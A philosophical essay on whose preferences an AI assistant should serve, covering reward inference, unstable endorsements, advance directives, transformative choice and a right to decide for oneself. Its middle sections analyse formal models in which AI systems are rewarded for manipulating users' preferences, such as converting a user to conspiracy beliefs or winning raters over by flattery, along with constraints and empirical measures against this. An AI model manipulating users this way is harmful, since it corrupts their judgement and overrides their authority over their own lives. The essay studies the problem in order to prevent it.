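They describe a person as a pair: a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner contains all the person's rationality and bias, and turns rewards into a policy *π*, which gives an action for every situation. A pair fits what the observer sees whenever *p*(*R*) = *π*. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. This is trivial to prove, because one possible planner produces *π* whatever reward it receives.

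Suppose a woman goes to the hospital on weekdays and to the chapel on Sundays, and has no other options. The table lists three agents who behave this way.

| Agent | Weekday, hospital | Weekday, chapel | Sunday, hospital | Sunday, chapel | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, reward *R* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | takes the highest reward |
| Anti-rational, reward −*R* | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | takes the lowest reward |
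| Habitual, no reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | hospital on weekdays, chapel on Sundays, regardless of reward |

Watching the agents for another nine years would not help tell them apart, because they always behave identically. An assistant built to increase reward should support the rational agent's routine and disrupt the anti-rational agent's, and it could do nothing for the habitual one. The assistant cannot avoid the risk by being cautious, either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, it would incur at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function.

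Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that far-fetched planner-reward pairs can't be ruled out by preferring simpler ones, as scientists often do with hypotheses that fit the data equally well. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Any pair that fits contains enough information to generate the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the table add almost no complexity to the policy, so they are among the simplest that fit. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds little complexity, so every sensible account of the woman has an almost equally simple counterpart in which she wants the exact opposite.

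A realistic account is probably longer, because it must specify the strength of each bias. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the formal results assume a programming language in which a few basic operations can be written briefly.

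To get further, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one is that people choose better options more often and make only random mistakes. This fails when mistakes are systematic. A person who stays up too late every night, for example, will seem to want to be tired. Other researchers model specific biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and estimate the bias and the preferences together. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the planner from data, but they still had to assume either that people are close to rational or that the rewards in some training tasks are known. Learning the bias could be more accurate than assuming the wrong one, but the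 method required an approximate planner, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it.

The woman may still have values, even though her behaviour does not identify them. Asking her helps, but her answers are also behaviour, and they reveal her values only if she is sincere and knows what she values. People routinely assume both things about each other. Facts about her brain might also distinguish the three agents, but someone would have to specify which brain process counts as valuing.

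### How steady people's endorsements are

Experiments give some reason to doubt that people know their own minds this well. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a paper survey of moral opinions and secretly reversed two of each person's answers. When participants turned the page, a slip carrying two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements with the opposite meaning next to the participants' original marks. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor internet traffic now seemed to have agreed that they should. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the view they had just rejected.

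Participants may have trusted the paper more than their memory, in which case the result would reveal little about their moral views. A later experiment is harder to explain this way. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly altered the political answers of 140 people, who corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, participants' opinions had still shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to give arguments, and a second experiment with 232 people replicated the pattern. Giving reasons is a large part of what philosophers mean by reflection, and here it helped to entrench views that the participants had never chosen. These studies come from overlapping teams, so independent replications would carry more weight.

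The order of questions can also change how people assess their own values, according to survey research cited by Armstrong and Mindermann. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of moral scenarios affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. They gave the scenarios in different orders to more than 300 philosophers and two comparison groups. In one well-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one person, in the first scenario, or pushes a man into its path, in the second. The order also affected whether philosophers later endorsed general principles, such as the doctrine that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

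Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested reflection more directly in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. The delay did not reduce the order effects, and philosophers who reported a stable prior opinion or expertise on the issue were no less susceptible. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. Some of the biases also affected the ethicists, though in some cases they were slightly less biased than the laypeople.

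These results support premise 2 for the short and imperfect reflection that people do. They are weaker evidence about someone with full information and unlimited time, who could notice an order effect and correct for it. People are also torn about trolley problems, whereas few would change their minds about petrol because of the order of the questions.

### Agreement among idealisations

The argument's conclusion is stronger than its premises justify. If idealisations disagree about some matters, those matters have no single answer, but everything else may have one. We can call an option determinately good for a person if she would favour it under every acceptable idealisation, determinately bad if she would favour it under none, and indeterminate otherwise. A reader's comment on *Against utilitarianism* compares this with baldness. Some people are bald even though no exact number of hairs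 separates them from everyone else, and likewise, even if two lives can't be compared, others may be comparable.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar restriction to humanity as a whole, drawing on people's wishes "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". The same restriction can apply within one person. Greenie's ideal selves disagree about her career, but all of them want the environment protected. Almost any version of the woman would want to know about the pension before setting a leaving date, and hardly any would want her to sign away the right to leave the community.

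How much a person's idealised selves agree depends on which idealisations a theorist accepts. If the theorist accepts the anti-rational reading of the person's behaviour, no agreement remains, because that reading reverses every preference. Excluding it takes a normative assumption, though one of the safest anyone could make. It is harder to justify excluding the Greenie who bombs power stations or the altruist who has read the novel, and theorists who exclude them may just be favouring the selves they like. More permissive theorists will find agreement on fewer things, and those are likely to be matters such as avoiding poison, on which people seldom need help. The idealised versions of the woman might all agree that she should check her pension but disagree about whether she should go.

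## Which moment in a person's life has authority

People's values also change in ordinary life, without any imagined idealisation. Suppose the woman resigns and joins the community, and five years later is glad that she did. If her younger self had watched a film of an ordinary day there, she might have torn up the letter. Both judgements are hers, though each self would think the other mistaken. More facts may not resolve the disagreement, because what she cares about has changed. An assistant that serves her reflective endorsement has to use her endorsement from a particular date, and the choice of date can determine the outcome.

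### Margo's directive

The best-known case involves an advance directive, in which a competent person sets down how doctors should treat her if she loses the capacity to decide. In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She read mystery novels, though her place in the book jumped from day to day, and she painted the same picture over and over. She seemed to him one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a directive years earlier, while fully competent, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she might get once she had dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

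Dworkin concluded that respect for Margo's autonomy means following the directive. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have experiential interests, in things they enjoy while they last, and critical interests, in living the kind of life they believe to be good.
2. Autonomy protects a person's ability to shape her life by her own convictions and character, not every wish she happens to have.
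3. Margo has lost that ability, so overriding her present wishes does not violate her autonomy.
4. She had the ability when she signed, and nobody capable of an autonomous decision has cancelled the directive since. It still binds.
5. Her critical interests survive too, because they concern her life as a whole. Years of dementia may make that life worse by her own standards, even if she enjoys them.

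Dworkin allowed that doctors might have other reasons to give her the antibiotics. They just could not claim to be respecting her autonomy.

The argument depends heavily on premise 2. On a rival view, autonomy matters because people usually know their own interests best. An old directive would then be weak evidence about the interests of a woman who did not foresee her present contentment when she wrote it. Dworkin rejected this view because people may make choices that they themselves think are bad for them, such as continuing to smoke. To support premise 4, he used the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in writing and then, temporarily out of his mind, begs for one. If he would recover and be appalled to learn that he had received blood, Dworkin thought that giving it would violate his autonomy. But Margo, unlike the Witness, will not recover to judge the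 decision, so the example supports her directive less than it seems to.

Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). Against premise 1, she doubted that most people think of their lives as wholes with a character to preserve. Many take things as they come, and a policy for everyone should not assume otherwise. Against premise 4, she argued that people who sign directives know little about what dementia will be like for them. A competent patient who refuses treatment talks to a doctor, hears about alternatives and can change her mind until the last minute. Margo's earlier self did none of this for the situation Margo is now in. Dresser also raised the possibility, drawn from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity, that so few memories and attitudes connect the two Margos that the earlier one is in effect giving orders about another person. On premise 5,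 she thought carers should give priority to what the patient can experience now, and that the state may protect a patient who can no longer protect herself.

The identity objection is probably the weakest of these, since it would also undermine Margo's claim to her own savings. The point about information is stronger, though it supports making directives better informed as much as it supports ignoring them. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska later challenged premise 3. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, and not merely want them, long after they have lost the ability to work out plans. On that view they retain some autonomy, and carers should help them act on what they value.

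Dworkin's case for the earlier self depends on the later one being incapable, so it doesn't help when both are competent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She is equally competent both times, so by premise 4 she has cancelled her directive, even though she gave it because she expected to make such a request.

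### Choosing to become someone else

Alice knows what fast food tastes like, but L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices whose results a person cannot picture in advance. Her fanciful example is an invitation to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted say that they love it, that you cannot understand until you try, and that you would love it too. A more ordinary case is having a first child, which teaches people something they could not have learned any other way and changes what they care about most.

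Under standard decision theory, the woman should multiply the value *u* of each possible outcome by its probability *p*, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total, Σ *pu*. Paul raises two problems with *u*. The woman can't assign the values because she doesn't know what religious life would be like for her. Even if she could, her present self and the nun she would become might assign different ones, and the formula does not determine which to use.

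Silver (2026) reports in *Don't Tell Me to Change* that Pettigrew, Isaacs and others think standard decision theory can cope, for example by treating the unknown value of a new life as a further uncertainty. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave her job and become a nun. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the life would be worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth −5, its expected value is 4, which she can compare with, say, 3 for staying in her job. This accounts for her ignorance, but someone still has to decide whether the 10 reflects her present values or the ones she would have as a nun. Reports from happy nuns don't settle that, since joining may be what made them happy with the life.

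Paul herself suggests that people can choose or decline such a change according to whether they want to discover who they would become. Farbod Akhlaghi (2023) builds a right on a similar thought. In Silver's account, people have a moral right to "revelatory autonomy", which is a right to decide for themselves to make a transformative choice and so find out how their lives will go and who they will be. Akhlaghi uses it to explain why others should not lightly interfere. He grounds the right in self-making rather than in the value of free choice as such. A person partly makes herself when she chooses the experiences that form her. On this view, the woman has authority tonight because the choice is hers, whatever the nun would think of it, and nobody has to show that the later self's values are better.

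One objection is that self-making seems to support staying the same as much as changing. Silver accepts this and adds a matching right to affirm who one has been by declining to change. His example is Samuel, a seventeen-year-old with enough credits to start university a year early. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by forcing him to go, even if he would be happier, and even if he had no plans for them to disrupt. Self-making therefore protects the person's decision whether to change, without favouring the earlier or the later self.

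Another difficulty is how much the right excludes. On Silver's thin notion of compulsion, someone who steps to one side of a footpath compels the person coming towards her to take the other. If interference is equally thin, an assistant that asks the woman whether she has thought about her pension is interfering with a transformative choice. Silver replies that interfering with a transformative choice requires a stronger reason than stepping to one side of a footpath does. He leaves open how strong, because that depends on how rights weigh against other considerations in general. He imagines someone telling Sarah Connor, the heroine of *The Terminator*, that she must have a child who will save humanity. He thinks that perhaps she ought to have the child, but that the demand would still wrong her.

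It is also unclear how much authorship the right secures. Akhlaghi concedes that people control whether they find out who they will become, but not necessarily who that is. If the community forms its novices by a strict routine, the woman chooses the routine, which then shapes who she becomes. Many people would accept that as self-making because she knew she was making a choice. The right has less to protect when there is no moment of choice. For example, someone who talks to an assistant every evening for a year may come to want different things without ever deciding to.

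### A system that changes its own judge

Most methods for training AI systems assume that a person's preferences do not change. The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that scores the move from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*. The system looks for a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

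Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, written *θ*, which cover anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each has its own reward function *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>. The transition function now gives the next cognitive state along with the next state of the world, so the system's actions can alter the person who evaluates them. Any self can score any step, including steps that occur while a different self is in place. A designer therefore has to choose whose scores to add up over the *H* steps of an interaction:

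- initial preferences: Σ *R*<sub>*θ*₀</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)
- current preferences: Σ *R*<sub>*θ*ₜ</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)
- final preferences: Σ *R*<sub>*θ*_H</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)

The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing the theories once makes him a believer, but he reverts as soon as the system stops showing them. The original Bob scores each step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. The converted Bob's scores are −100 and 100, respectively. The table adds up the scores over two steps and over three, starting from the original Bob.

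| Whose scores count | Leave him alone, 2 steps | Convert him, 2 steps | Leave him alone, 3 steps | Convert him, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |
| Current | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Final | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |

Over two steps, converting Bob produces a positive total only if his final preferences are the standard. If each step is judged by his current preferences at that step, the original Bob's −100 cancels the convert's 100. A third step brings that total to 100, and each further step adds another 100.

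Judging influence by a person's final preferences does worst here. This standard ignores Bob's earlier preferences, so the system is rewarded for converting him, even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues therefore call it a "carte blanche" for influence. It is still appealing because people usually understand a thing better afterwards. They think reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this standard, since raters judge a response after reading it, when flattery may already have worked on them. The comparison relies on simplifying assumptions about the training.

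Judging by current preferences means scoring each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. Recommender systems trained on clicks do something close to this. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under this standard, influencing the person becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead, provided that the long-run average reward after the influence exceeds the best average available without it. Their proof covers cases with two possible reward functions, predictable transitions and no way to reverse the change. Shortening the planning period does not always remove the incentive to influence people. In another of their examples, clickbait earns a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so only a system with a short planning period would choose it.

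Following initial preferences protects the original Bob only because he came first. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the same standard requires the system to keep him one, and to convert him again if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Following initial preferences can also lead a system to change a person in a way he later rejects. In their example, adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that follows his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, even though by then he scores every step at −10.

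The same numbers also fit the case of Diana, who is slumped on the sofa with her phone and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her. Once nudged, she has energy, is glad of it, and wants nudges even on days when she will be tired. Many people would side with the later Diana, even though the original Bob may seem the one to trust. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not settle whom to trust, because the two cases are mathematically identical. They differ in how the change came about, and perhaps in what each person came to want.

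Adding scores across selves is also contestable, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that a score of 100 means the same to both Bobs. If each could adjust his scores in response to the other's, the original Bob might score conspiracies at −1,000, the convert would raise his own score, and the escalation would continue indefinitely.

They compare eight standards. One, their own proposal, accepts a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, and then discards any policy that another acceptable one beats. In both Bob's and Diana's cases, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. They find that each of the eight standards either permits influence that seems objectionable or is too cautious to be of much use. The examples are tiny, and they show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would. Another important limitation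 here is that people in the model can score actions but have no direct way to express a preference about how they themselves may change, such as "persuade me if you can, but don't wear me down".

### Endorsement at a chosen end time

Kanwal and Tran try to supply what the model lacks. They keep the idea that preferences belong to the changing state of the world, and let the system pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being only within limits, which they call meta-preferences. Reflective endorsement is one of them. Let *τ* be everything that happens up to a chosen end time *T*, and let *θ*<sub>*T*</sub> be the person's preference state at that time. The quantity *D*<sub>refl</sub>(*τ*; *θ*<sub>*T*</sub>) measures how dissatisfied she is, looking back. It is high if she would now prefer some readily available revision of what happened. The system passes if the dissatisfaction stays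 below a set tolerance:

*D*<sub>refl</sub>(*τ*; *θ*<sub>*T*</sub>) ≤ *ε*<sub>refl</sub>

The choice of end time, *T*, can change the result. A system that talked a heavy drinker into stopping might fail if *T* fell in the second week and pass if *T* fell in the second year. Kanwal and Tran say that endorsement, as they define it, depends on the time horizon, and they mention evaluating over a longer window as an alternative.

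Like Frankfurt's test, this one on its own passes a successful manipulator, because the person who judges at *T* is the one the system has produced. The converted Bob's dissatisfaction is low when he looks back, because he would score being left alone at −100 a step. A manipulator fails the test if the victim comes to resent what happened, so moving *T* later helps only if the effect of the manipulation wears off.

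Kanwal and Tran target manipulation most directly with a constraint called bounded influence. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The gap may not exceed a fixed size at any step, and the sum of the gaps may not exceed a budget over the whole period. If the budget is small enough, the system may not convert Bob, however pleased he would be. They also require epistemic integrity, which means the system may not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs on which a person's preferences depend. This would rule out converting Bob by telling him falsehoods. They apply the requirement only to factual error, not to moral disagreement.

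Their other constraints protect less against a thorough manipulator. Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, but if all the layers have changed together, no conflict remains. Empowerment requires the system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants, so it may not constrain a system that is confident in the preferences it has instilled.

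Bounded influence limits the amount of change, whatever its direction. A good teacher may change a student more than an advertiser changes a customer, which is why Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where a person's existing course involves something like addiction. The formula can also miss influence because it compares averages. A system equally likely to push the woman hard towards the community or hard away from it could leave her average preferences unchanged. And choosing a baseline means deciding how she ought to have developed without the system, which reopens the dispute about whose standpoint counts.

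### What conversations show about later endorsement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard when there are only four levels.

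| Kind of distortion | A severe case | Rate of severe potential | Rate of signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies invented facts | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | the user systematically hands moral judgement to the assistant | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none detected |
| Action | the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

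The last column also draws on conversations with moderate potential. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, against under 1 per cent for software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. The data come from one week of conversations with one company's product, and about 60 per cent of those conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

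Sharma and colleagues also looked at a separate set of conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, on which users had chosen to leave feedback. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Judged by their current preferences, these users were better served than most. Training on such ratings could reward the behaviour, though the researchers acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. Moderate or severe cases also became more common in this set over time. The researchers do not know why, and the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

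The ratings are weak evidence about later endorsement, because people give them at the time, but the transcripts contain a little more. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back, sometimes almost at once, to say they regretted it, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Most users who had acted on a distorted belief expressed no regret and went on believing it. Someone who relied on endorsement at the end of the conversation would count the users who regretted their messages as harmed, and most of those who acted on a distorted belief as content.

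The method also misses any regret that a user does not voice in the same conversation. It would not capture a woman who resigned on an assistant's advice and regretted it by the summer, or one who became gladder every year. Sharma and colleagues therefore say their rates of actual distortion are probably a lower bound, and they do not take the empty cell in the table as evidence that nobody's value judgements changed. To learn what people endorse later, researchers would have to interview them again after months or years. They would also need a comparison group, because the converted Bob would give a good report too. Experiments of roughly this kind are possible. Kanwal and Tran cite one in which researchers randomly assigned people to give up Facebook before the 2018 US elections. Those who gave it up followed the news less, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being.

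## Whether individuals can hold a right to have their own endorsement count

Suppose researchers ran follow-up interviews for ten years and learned to predict which people end up glad that they left secure jobs for religious communities. An assistant could then steer the woman towards the choice she would later endorse. She might still object that the decision was hers, even if she expected the assistant to be right. She would be claiming a right to be the person whose endorsement settles the matter, regardless of the quality of the outcome.

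### The parts of the right

People use "a right" for several different relations. The American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld separated them in 1913 and paired each with the position it creates for someone else. A person has a claim when someone else owes her a duty. She has a power when she can change what people owe or are permitted to do, as a seller does by signing a contract, and anyone whose position she can change is under a liability. She has an immunity when others cannot change her position in some respect, and they are under a disability. Hohfeld's fourth relation, the privilege, is freedom from a duty. The right the woman has in mind would combine a power, an immunity and a claim.

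| Part | What it gives her | What it means for others | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | she settles a matter within her sphere by endorsing an option | a liability: her decision changes what they may do | an assistant acting for her ignores her decision to leave |
| Immunity | nobody can replace her as the one who settles it | a disability: they cannot transfer the decision to a forecast, a relative or a vote | a company treats its prediction of her view as her decision |
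| Claim | nobody may corrupt her reflection | a duty not to deceive or manipulate her | someone feeds her false reports about the community |

Someone with a disability in this sense lacks the authority to do something but may still be physically able to do it. A company can make its software follow a forecast of what a person would decide, but that does not make the forecast her decision, just as forging her signature does not sell her house.

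Only the claim imposes a duty directly, but the power and the immunity would be worth little if others had no duty to act on her decision and leave it with her. An AI assistant is poorly suited to owe these duties, since nobody can sue it or get compensation from it, so they fall on people and organisations. The developer should not train the system to win users over by bypassing their judgement, or to replace their decisions with its forecasts. The deployer, the business that offers the system to users, has its own duties. If the hospital gives its staff an assistant and secretly instructs it to discourage resignations, the hospital wrongs the woman even if the developer did nothing wrong. The state should provide a remedy when companies break these duties, and it has no more authority than they do to hand her decision to somebody else. Private individuals owe duties too, so her brother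 must not send her forged letters from unhappy former members.

A power without an immunity would last only until somebody withdrew it. Joel Feinberg's *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983) describes this difference using states. A region with home rule governs itself by permission, which the central government can take back, while a sovereign state governs itself by right. An assistant that defers to its users only because current company policy requires it gives them something like home rule. Because even a sovereign can be deceived, the right must also include the claim against corruption.

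*The Right to Mental Autonomy* (Ratoff, 2024) offers an account of what counts as corruption. Philosophers and lawyers usually describe the right to mental autonomy as a right against significant interference with a person's mind without her consent, which leaves unclear why arguing with someone is permissible and drugging her is not. Ratoff answers that people have a right to form their attitudes in light of reasons. He discusses an example from Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in which one barista secretly puts a mild antidepressant in a gloomy customer's coffee and another puts a mild asthma medicine in a wheezy customer's. Both interfere with the body to a similar degree, but the antidepressant seems worse, which suggests that people have a right over their minds in addition to the right over their bodies.

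On Ratoff's analysis, an assistant may tell the woman about her pension and argue with her about it, but may not use subliminal messages or nudges that give her no reasons. The assistant could still manipulate her by offering only true and relevant reasons that all favor one side. She would form her attitude in light of reasons, but the assistant would have chosen them. The claim should probably cover selective presentation too, at least when she relies on the assistant for most of what she knows about her options.

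### An argument for giving it to individuals

The case for the right can be put as follows:

1. Some decisions, such as which career to follow or which church to join, directly affect mainly the interests of the person who makes them.
2. A competent adult has the final say over these decisions, even when somebody else would choose better for her.
3. Others owe her this authority. It is more than a benefit that they have reason to give her.
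4. She does not have the final say if someone substitutes a forecast or a collective ranking for her decision, or corrupts the thinking that leads to it.
5. So she has a power to settle these decisions, an immunity against being replaced and a claim against corruption.

Feinberg supports premise 2. He compares a person to a sovereign state whose territory includes her body, her privacy, her property and the most important decisions about her life. He thinks her right to decide does not derive from her own good and takes priority over it. He also considers the view that the right matters only because people usually choose well for themselves, or only because interference always does more harm than it prevents, which is hard to believe. Others weigh the right against the person's good case by case.

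Feinberg asks readers to imagine being overruled themselves. The woman would welcome correction if she were simply wrong about a fact, but she would not want someone else's judgement forced on her if the dispute were about which risks are reasonable given what she values. She might even know that the move will be bad for her and accept that for the sake of her faith. People who regret such choices don't always wish someone had stopped them. Feinberg concedes that he can't prove the doctrine and appeals to attitudes that most people already hold about their own lives.

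Joel Feinberg treats personal sovereignty as all or nothing, like that of a nation. A single foreign fishing boat in a nation's waters violates its sovereignty just as a squadron of jets over its capital does, although the jets are more serious. Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, calls this absolutism fanaticism. Every right protects an interest that others can damage a little or a lot. The right against theft, for example, covers both a house and a spare shirt button. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every choice both restrict people for their own good, but the seat belt law barely affects their control over their lives. Arneson concludes that an interference can be right if it reduces someone's self-determination very little and spares her an enormous harm.

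This objection is convincing against an absolute right, but the argument does not need one, because an emergency can outweigh a person's right without transferring it to whoever steps in. Someone who delays the woman's letter by ten minutes because she seems drunk may be justified in overriding her claim, but he does not acquire the authority to decide whether she resigns.

For premise 3, Stephen Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, distinguishes autonomy as a benefit from autonomy as something people can demand. In his example, a middle-aged daughter staying with her parents does not want to eat her broccoli. The parents might weigh how much she values making her own choices against her health, and conclude that she would be better off if they pressed her. Darwall thinks they would probably be mistaken, but that their main fault would be to treat the question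 as one about her welfare and so fail to recognise her authority to decide what she eats. If she objects, she is making a demand as well as telling them a further fact about what is good for her, and they are accountable to her if they ignore the demand. Anybody may blame them, but they owe an apology to her in particular.

Suppose a developer could protect a million users from later manipulation by running a secret experiment that manipulates a thousand users now. If autonomy is only a good to promote, the developer has more reason to run the experiment, because it would protect far more users than it manipulates. But if each user can demand that the developer respect her autonomy, the developer has a reason not to manipulate the thousand, however many others would benefit. Darwall also suggests that this demand explains why many utilitarians and economists moved from counting people's pleasures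 to counting their preferences, since people seemed entitled to something like a vote on what concerns them. If he is right, part of the appeal of aggregating preferences comes from the same authority that supports an individual right.

None of this shows that *reflective* endorsement should have the final say. Feinberg's sovereignty protects a choice that is voluntary enough, and the choice must be more voluntary when the possible harm is more serious and irreversible. Arneson applies this to young people who choose to smoke knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view, the expected regret gives nobody a reason to stop them, because the present self has authority over the future one. Similarly, what the woman would endorse in five years does not bind her tonight. An assistant may check that she is sober, uncoerced and aware of the pension, and may check more carefully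 than if she were booking a holiday. Once her choice is voluntary enough, she can also decide whether to reflect further. The argument therefore supports a right to reflect and then decide, but it does not entitle anyone else to hold her to a reflective judgement she has not made.

### Having the last word and living by one's values

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, distinguishes two senses of "autonomy", sovereignty and non-alienation. A person is sovereign over a matter if she has the last word on it. She is non-alienated to the extent that her values or deep commitments determine what happens. The two usually go together, because people who decide for themselves tend to follow what they care about, but Enoch notes that one can exist without the other. A law may fit a citizen's principles although she never consented to it, and interfering with a weak-willed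 person may bring his life closer to his own values while denying him the last word.

Suppose the woman has told her assistant for months that she would never leave her colleagues in the lurch. Late one night, furious with her manager, she asks it to send a letter giving a week's notice. The assistant points out that this would leave the office short-handed at the end of the financial year, but she tells it to send the letter anyway. An assistant meant to promote non-alienation has good reason to hold the letter until morning, since a longer notice period would fit her commitments better, while one meant to respect her sovereignty should send it. Asking her again would not avoid the conflict between these two aims, because the assistant has already told her everything relevant.

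Reflective preferences are useful evidence of whether people are alienated, but they do not give anyone the authority to decide. A system that knew people's deepest commitments could arrange their jobs, friendships and towns to match without letting any of them make the final decision about anything.

Enoch argues that consent can change what others may do to a person because an autonomous life is a better one. Someone whose consent made no difference to what others were allowed to do with her body or belongings would have little part in shaping her own life. Sovereignty is so close to having this power that it cannot do much to explain why people have it, so non-alienation has to provide part of the explanation. This argument does not justify overriding people whenever that would fit their values better, because Enoch thinks that non-alienation is only part of the explanation and that consent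 may keep some of its force even when the value behind it is not at stake.

Having the final say is not always enough either. Enoch argues that a person is less autonomous in following a preference that injustice caused, and that the reasons against interfering with her are weaker. This would apply to the deferential wife if she learned to want the only life open to girls. He draws only tentative political conclusions, partly because interfering would still take away some of her sovereignty.

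### Choices, preferences and the will

In *Respect for what?*, Kalle Grill asks what people respect when they respect somebody's will. He thinks liberals have seldom needed to answer this because they assume that people know the relevant facts, have coherent preferences and act on them, in which case a person's choice, preference and will would coincide. But people often choose one thing while preferring another, and would prefer something else again if they knew more. Grill argues that others then have reason to respect a person's choice, her actual preferences and her "true" preferences.

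He supports this with two examples. In the first, someone who doesn't care which of two identical hummus wraps he gets takes the one on the left. If a colleague swapped it for the other, this would frustrate no preference but would still be slightly disrespectful, so choices matter in themselves. In the second, a hiker has brought no coat and prefers stylish jackets to warm ones. Her friends have some reason to lend her a stylish jacket, although a warm one would be better for her, so preferences also matter, even when the person has no choice to make.

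To show why true preferences matter, Grill adapts Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill thought a bystander with no time to warn the man could pull him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. In Grill's version, the man believes that crossing will save his family, which he cares about more than his own life, but his family is beyond help. Taken together, his actual preferences favour letting him cross. But his preference for saving his family can't be satisfied, and without it the rest favour stopping him.

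Grill defines a person's true preferences as the relevant ones that remain after dropping as few as possible, and keeping the stronger ones, so that the world could satisfy the rest together. A man who would pay $5 to eat his cake and $7 to keep it truly prefers to keep it. This definition avoids imagining a fully informed self who might want something quite different, but whoever applies it must decide which preferences the world can satisfy. Grill discusses an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carries a card refusing blood transfusions. He thinks her hope of living forever in an earthly paradise will not come true, so it is not a true preference. Without it, her wish to recover may be stronger than her wish to avoid blood, and doctors would have some reason to give her a transfusion out of respect for her. He adds that there would still be something morally bad about overriding her choice.

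An assistant built on this idea might use its designer's view of religion to determine what the woman wants. It might decide that God does not exist, that her hopes for convent life therefore cannot be fulfilled, and that she truly prefers accounting.

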